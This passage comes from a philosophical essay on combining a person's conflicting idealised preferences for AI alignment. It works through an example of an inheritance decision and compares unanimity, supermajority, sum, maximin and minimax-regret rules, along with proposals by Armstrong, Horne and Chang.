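This kind of agreement can be more important than it looks when we count comparisons. The only advice all four Anas share is to avoid speculation, which rules out just one of Ana's five options. But speculation is worth −5, −3, −6 and −4 to the four Anas, while the worst results among the other options are 0 for the city and farm Anas, −1 for the philosopher Ana and −2 for the touring Ana. Avoiding speculation therefore protects all of them from their worst outcome, even though it does not tell the agent what to do instead.

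Part of Carlsmith's reply does not fit the unanimity ordering, however. He allows that a few idealised selves might have bizarre aims while most did not. Under unanimity, a single admissible self who preferred a pile of bricks to a school would stop the ordering from ranking the school higher. Following the majority would require a rule that can overrule the minority, and such a rule has its own drawbacks.

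### Is finding no agreement a sign of a bad method?

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry about Yudkowsky's proposal, gives a different reply, which distinguishes local disagreement from total disagreement. If people's extrapolated wishes agree that nobody should be killed by a paperclip-making machine but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings. If their extrapolated wishes agree on nothing, the designers "probably picked a silly way" to define extrapolated volition and should think again.

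Choosing a method because it finds agreement could be circular. If theorists reject every method that finds no agreement, the method they keep will find some, whether or not people's idealised preferences agree.

But a test isn't circular if we know the right answer beforehand, as when we check a thermometer in melting ice. In Arbital's example, we have good reason to believe that nearly everyone would still want not to be killed after learning more, so a method that fails to find this preference has probably gone wrong. The same reasoning would count against a method on which Ana's idealisations disagreed about losing all her money for nothing.

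The test is only as reliable as our prior confidence in the answer. Nobody knew in advance that every idealised Ana would prefer the hospital to the bank, so the touring Ana's dissent is not a sign of error. The test therefore supports a core of things we were already sure of, and it gives no reason to expect agreement about anything contested. Relying on present confidence is also in some tension with the purpose of idealisation, which was to correct people's present views.

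Arbital's further reason for expecting some agreement is that it must be possible to help people, at least by giving starving people pizza with a topping they like. But help doesn't always require complete agreement. If two people want juice, only one kind can be brought, and no kind appeals to both, Arbital recommends a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, with a coin flip if necessary to decide who gets their way. Both would agree that the juice should not be poisoned. A rule for settling disagreements determines the flavour, so being able to help them does not show that their wishes agree about it.

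Arbital also explains why Yudkowsky limits the number of attempts. A project that needed a dozen attempts would probably end up with the first method whose remaining flaws were all hidden, rather than one without flaws. A theorist would run the same risk by looking for grounds to exclude the touring Ana only after noticing that she had removed two comparisons from the core. There might be good grounds, for example if she had never learned what the hospital would do for the town. But they would have to concern her claim to speak for Ana, and her disagreement with the other three is not evidence against that claim.

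## Ways to get more decisions from the same set, and their costs

The easiest way to enlarge Ana's shared core is to remove one version of her from the representing set, but the choice of version affects which project is eliminated. Without the farm Ana, the hospital ranks above the wetland, so the agent has seven of the ten comparisons instead of six, and the wetland is no longer undominated. Removing the city Ana instead would give eight comparisons, but it would eliminate the music school and keep the wetland.

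Other remedies keep all three Anas and combine their preferences using a more decisive rule, or ask the real Ana to choose. Each requires an assumption that the unanimity ordering does not.

### Removing suspect members

Anyone who removes the farm Ana must hold that she has a weaker claim to speak for Ana than the others do, and the admissibility tests discussed earlier don't show this. Bernheim and Rangel face a similar task when they look for grounds to delete some of a person's choices before judging her welfare. They most trust evidence that the person misunderstood her options. In one example, a man chooses x when he hears the options described, and y when he has to read part of the description. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows that his visual processing is impaired, we should go by his choice of x. This evidence concerns how he took in the information, and it would count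 equally if his choices had been reversed.

When the evidence is weaker, Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a choice as provisionally suspect, leaving it out, and checking whether the conclusions change when it is included again. Ana's agent could do the same and report that the hospital ranks above the wetland only if the farm Ana is left out.

Misunderstanding is a less useful reason to delete an idealisation than to delete an ordinary choice, because an idealisation is supposed to have corrected it already. If the farm Ana prefers the wetland because she wrongly thinks the hospital will have no emergency ward, the obvious remedy is to correct her and ask again. If she knows the facts and still prefers the wetland, misunderstanding is no reason to remove her.

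Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping only choices that form a coherent pattern, which can settle many more comparisons. For the woman whose impatience grew as a reward came closer, a reward on Saturday had to be worth more than 96 to rank above one worth 6 on Tuesday, because she might face the decision in stages. If an economist deletes staged decisions and keeps those in which she commits herself once and for all, the threshold falls to 12. But Bernheim and Rangel have no general definition of coherence, since any choice is coherent when taken alone. Each of the three Anas is coherent too, so coherence doesn't single out the farm Ana.

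### Letting a large majority decide

A supermajority rule ranks x above y if at least a certain share of the idealisations prefer x. This can rank many more pairs than requiring unanimity. Suppose there are fifty idealisations, and each independently gives the common verdict on a pair with probability 0.9. By the formula given earlier, they are unanimous about 0.5 per cent of the time. But at least forty of them agree about 99 per cent of the time, so a rule with an 80 per cent threshold ranks nearly every pair. If the probability is 0.7, the same rule ranks only about 8 per cent of pairs.

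These figures assume that dissent is scattered. In the earlier example where the idealisations either all followed something in the actual Ana or split at random, fifty of them were unanimous on about 80 per cent of pairs. An 80 per cent threshold adds almost no decisions there, because when fifty idealisations split at random, as many as forty hardly ever agree.

The rule can also produce an intransitive ranking. Suppose one idealisation ranks Ana's options in the order hospital, music school, wetland, bank, speculation. Each of four others repeats the previous ranking with its first choice moved to the bottom. Four of the five then prefer the hospital to the music school, the music school to the wetland, the wetland to the bank, the bank to speculation, and speculation to the hospital. With an 80 per cent threshold, the rule therefore ranks the options in a cycle.

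With n options, only a threshold above (n − 1)/n is certain to prevent circles. If more than four fifths of the idealisations support each of the five preferences in a circle, less than a fifth reject each one. The dissenters together can't include everyone, so at least one idealisation would have to hold all five preferences, which no transitive ranking allows. For a hundred options, the threshold has to exceed 99 per cent. For Ana's five, a safe threshold allows a single dissenter only if there are at least six idealisations, so with three it requires unanimity. Even a threshold that prevents circles can rank one option above a second, and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third. If 90 per cent prefer the hospital to the music school and 90 per cent prefer the music school to the wetland, perhaps only 80 per cent prefer the hospital to the wetland.

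The rule also needs a way to count. Bernheim and Rangel reject a similar proposal to follow what a person usually chooses and ignore the exceptions. An economist can increase the number of choice conditions by describing them more finely, so that number means little. Counting how often a person meets each condition might give the opposite result. A rare condition may also be the best one for choosing, as when someone understands the options only if they are presented in one particular way. The lives Ana might have led include far more childhoods than courses of moral philosophy, but that doesn't show that the philosopher Ana deserves less attention.

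### Sums, worst cases and regrets

Three familiar rules combine the idealisations' numbers instead of counting heads:

- The sum rule adds up each option's values and chooses the highest total.
- Maximin chooses the option whose lowest value is highest.
- Minimax regret compares each option with every idealisation's favourite. The shortfall is that idealisation's regret, and the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

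The hospital scores 2 points less than the city Ana's favourite, 5 less than the farm Ana's and the same as the philosopher Ana's, so its largest regret is 5.

| Use of the inheritance | Sum | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Music school | 8 | −1 | 6 |
| Wetland | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| Speculation | −14 | −6 | 13 |
| Leaving it in the bank | 0 | 0 | 8 |

All three rules choose the hospital and rank all ten pairs, though they disagree about the order below first place. Their agreement on the hospital depends on the units we use for the farm Ana's values, even though multiplying all her values by 10, or by 0.1, leaves her preferences unchanged.

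| Farm Ana's values | Sum | Maximin | Minimax regret | Unanimity ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Six comparisons |
| Multiplied by 10 | Wetland | Hospital | Wetland | The same six |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | Hospital | Wetland | Hospital | The same six |

Maximin depends on the zero points as well. Subtracting 2 from all of the farm Ana's values lowers the hospital's worst case to 0 and leaves the wetland's at 1, so maximin chooses the wetland.

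The rules therefore need a common scale, which is hard to construct from the preferences themselves. A theorist might give each Ana's favourite option the value 1 and her least favourite the value 0. The wetland then beats the hospital on the sum rule, by 2.36 to 2.35. But if Ana's family has already ruled out speculation, the bottom of each scale moves up, and the hospital wins by 2.04 to 1.93. Which project gets the money would therefore depend on whether speculation is still available, even though every Ana ranks it last.

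Regret depends on which options are available, even when the scale is fixed. Suppose Ana could also fund an opera house worth (13, −5, −5). The hospital's largest regret rises to 7, because the city Ana rates the opera house 7 higher than the hospital, while the music school's stays at 6. Minimax regret now selects the music school, although no Ana has changed how she compares it with the hospital.

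Maximin and minimax regret also favour gambling. A coin toss between the hospital and the wetland, worth (3.5, 4.5, 3.5), has a better worst case than either project and a largest regret of only 4.5. An agent following either rule would therefore rather toss the coin than fund the hospital. After the toss, the agent would want to toss again, whichever project the coin had selected.

### Caution as a reason for maximin

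Economists have given a deeper argument for maximin in the case of incomplete beliefs. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, distinguish choices that a person can convince others are right from choices that others can't convince her are wrong. They represent the first by a unanimity ordering over a set of probability distributions. The second has to cover every pair, since she must eventually decide. Two axioms link the rankings:

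- Consistency: if x ranks at least as high as y in the unanimity ordering, it also does so in the complete ranking.
- Caution: if an uncertain option does not rank at least as high as a certain one in the unanimity ordering, the certain one ranks at least as high in the complete ranking.

Given some standard conditions on both rankings, the axioms hold exactly when the complete ranking follows maximin over the same set of distributions. The earlier example of a developer who would build the hospital if the town granted a permit helps show why. Suppose only the philosopher Ana's values count. Her expected utility for the venture ranges from −1 to 1, depending on the chance of a permit.

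The venture does at least as well as a certain outcome worth −1, whatever that chance is, so by Consistency it ranks at least as high. A certain outcome worth slightly more than −1 does better than the venture at some of the chances the evidence supports, so by Caution that outcome ranks at least as high as the venture. The venture must therefore count as worth exactly −1, its value in the worst case.

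Gilboa and colleagues describe Caution as much more demanding than Consistency, and acknowledge the common complaint that it is unreasonable to judge an option by its worst case. Without Caution, the person could apply maximin to a subset of the original distributions. If her complete ranking also had to satisfy independence, that subset would contain only one distribution. For Ana, the equivalent would be choosing one idealisation or one average, which raises again the question of who belongs in the set.

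The argument doesn't transfer easily to incomplete tastes. Gilboa and colleagues combine many probability distributions with a single utility function, so a certain outcome is worth the same under every distribution. In Ana's case, no outcome has a shared value until somebody fixes a common scale. The bank is worth 0 to all three Anas only because we set each one's zero there.

### Regret as a guide to questions

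Minimax regret is more attractive when an agent can ask questions. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) studies a machine that plans many steps ahead but knows only upper and lower bounds on the reward its user attaches to each action in each situation. The machine chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret, so no other plan can beat it by more than a known amount, whatever the user's true rewards are. Maximin gives no such guarantee, and Regan and Boutilier find that it tends to produce overly conservative plans.

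The machine asks whether a particular reward is above or below the middle of its range. It concentrates on rewards with wide ranges that matter most to its current plan or to the rival plan that might beat it. In small random problems with fifty unknown rewards, it found an optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, while 67.8 per cent of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remained. In a larger problem about dividing computing resources between two servers, it came close to an optimal plan after asking about 12 per cent of the 900 rewards, whereas questions based on maximin covered 68 per cent.

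An agent can therefore choose well without settling most comparisons, if it finds out which ones affect the decision. But these questions work because the user has one true set of rewards for the agent to learn. Ana's agent already knows what all three Anas want, so if it funds the hospital, the farm Ana's regret will be 5 no matter how many questions it asks.

### Building one utility function

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes constructing a single utility function from a person's conflicting preferences, using rules set in advance. The procedure starts with what Armstrong calls partial preferences, each of which compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor, and is weighted by how strongly the person feels. Some emerge only in answer to hypothetical questions, which must not be so long or strange that they change the person's mind. The procedure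 extends each partial preference to all possible outcomes and adds the results together according to their weights. The person's preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights.

An early version, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, aims for a result that is adequate but not necessarily elegant. The result must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and a strong value must have a strong influence on it unless other values oppose that value strongly. In the essay's example, a person likes bacon and wants to stay slim, so the AI weighs the two wishes and looks for the best compromise. If the person also says they aren't worried about their weight, this can cancel the wish to be slim but can't turn it into a wish to be fat.

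Suppose a person has no view about liposuction, but would oppose it after hearing a description that began "lazy people can cheat by" and not after one that began "efficient people can optimise by". A representing set could include both attitudes. Armstrong's procedure averages them over possible futures in which the person thinks about the question without undue influence from the AI. It therefore needs probabilities for those futures and a definition of undue influence, and Armstrong leaves both to be worked out. Armstrong also recognises that an average may fit nobody. If a person is equally likely to end up caring about something fully or not at all, the AI gives it half weight, which no future version of the person will share.

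The ranking can depend on the details of the rules. In one version, each comparison added half a point to the preferred option and took half a point from the other. Suppose Ana prefers the hospital to the wetland, and the wetland to both the bank and speculation. The hospital scores 0.5. The wetland loses half a point and gains one point, so it also scores 0.5 and ties with the hospital, even though Ana prefers the hospital. If she also preferred the wetland to the music school, the wetland would rank above the hospital. Armstrong replaced this rule with one that chooses utilities whose differences fit the stated strengths of the preferences as closely as possible. If those strengths are equal, the new rule ranks the hospital above the wetland in both cases.

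Armstrong doesn't claim to discover an existing utility function, and hopes that the remaining arbitrary choices won't matter much as long as every reasonable version avoids disaster. Accepting those choices yields a function that ranks everything, including lotteries. Armstrong also expects a utility function to be more stable than other kinds of goal in an AI that can modify itself. But the hope that the arbitrary choices won't matter much needs evidence. Avoiding disaster is also what the shared core does best, so the arbitrary rules would mostly settle choices like the one between the hospital and the wetland, where different versions could easily disagree.

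Many people would reject any set of values that a machine computed for them, however it was weighted, because they believe nobody should tell them what they want. One of Armstrong's suggestions is to involve the person in constructing the set.

### Handing the choice back to Ana

Alex Horne, who argued that idealisation multiplies a person's possible selves, gives the actual person a much larger role. On Horne's view, you should do what your ideal self would want you to do, where your ideal self is the one you would choose to be if you were aware of all the candidates. Like a trustee, that self has authority to decide what is good for you. If Ana chose the philosopher Ana, that self's ranking would settle all ten comparisons and put the hospital first. Ana could not use this procedure to choose a compromise, such as the clinic, that no ideal self recommends.

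Horne also considers letting the ideal selves vote, and expects that some voting rule could work. The objection is that most people could never find out the result. They might also have no motive to follow it, because the selves in the majority could have incompatible reasons for supporting the same option. People who base a person's good on her desires usually do so to keep it close to what moves her, and Horne thinks a choice by the actual person keeps it closer than a vote would.

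Horne argues that the actual person can have the last word, even though her ignorance was the reason for idealising, because idealisation has made every candidate consistent and fully informed. A change of mind need not be a mistake either. If Ana chooses the philosopher Ana and later leans towards the farm Ana, her ideal selves are now idealisations of someone who has made a commitment. One of them may still favour the wetland after taking the drawbacks of switching into account.

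Bernheim and Rangel object to asking a person which of her conflicting choices should count, and their objection applies here too. Treating her answer as superior requires a separate argument, and one could equally ask her to choose at the next level up, with no natural place to stop. Horne's theory also needs Ana's choice between her ideal selves to be determinate. If she would favour whichever life she learned about first, that choice is indeterminate too.

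Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, proposes a practical way for AI systems to return choices to people, though she wants the systems to work with values instead of preferences. She argues that current systems can give only three answers about a pair of options: choose one, choose the other, or flip a coin. She would add a fourth, that the choice is hard because the options are on a par. The system would then refer the choice to people.

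Suppose a hiring system finds that one candidate is more productive and another is more creative, and reports a hard choice. The hiring committee can commit to productivity. The system then makes the smallest change to its weights that puts the productive candidate ahead, and uses the new weights for later applicants. Alternatively, the committee can pick a candidate without committing to either quality, in which case the weights stay the same.

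For Chang, only an actual commitment can create a new reason for an option, so even a perfect prediction of what the committee would do is no substitute. If the committee only pretended to commit, the system would rank some later candidates whom it should have reported as hard choices. Horne's theory instead depends on what Ana would choose if she knew about all her ideal selves, so an agent that could predict her answer would not need to ask.

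Chang accepts that her design would be slower and never fully autonomous, and that it would suit some fields badly because they contain too many hard choices. She regards these as proper limits on what machines should decide. The delay would matter little for a single inheritance, but it would matter more for an agent that made hundreds of decisions a day, unless each of Ana's commitments settled many later cases.

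### Whether this abandons extrapolation

The larger the shared core, the more of the original project survives. With Ana's three idealisations, the agent can recommend against speculation and the bank, and let her choose among the projects. She might have chosen one of the two rejected options out of inertia. If the touring Ana is also admissible, the idealisations rule out only speculation, which leaves nearly every decision to the present Ana.

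Her choice could also rest on an error that the idealisations had removed, such as a false belief that the music school would offer free lessons to adults. The agent can correct the error before she decides, and explain what each idealised Ana valued and why. This is itself a small idealisation, and whoever gives the explanation could influence the result, as the two descriptions of liposuction did. But it requires much less of the theory than imagining Ana with a different childhood, and the real Ana can object if the explanation seems slanted.

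None of this helps when there is nobody to ask. If Ana had died before deciding, her executor would face the same three projects and have to adopt one of the other rules or make a judgement on her behalf.
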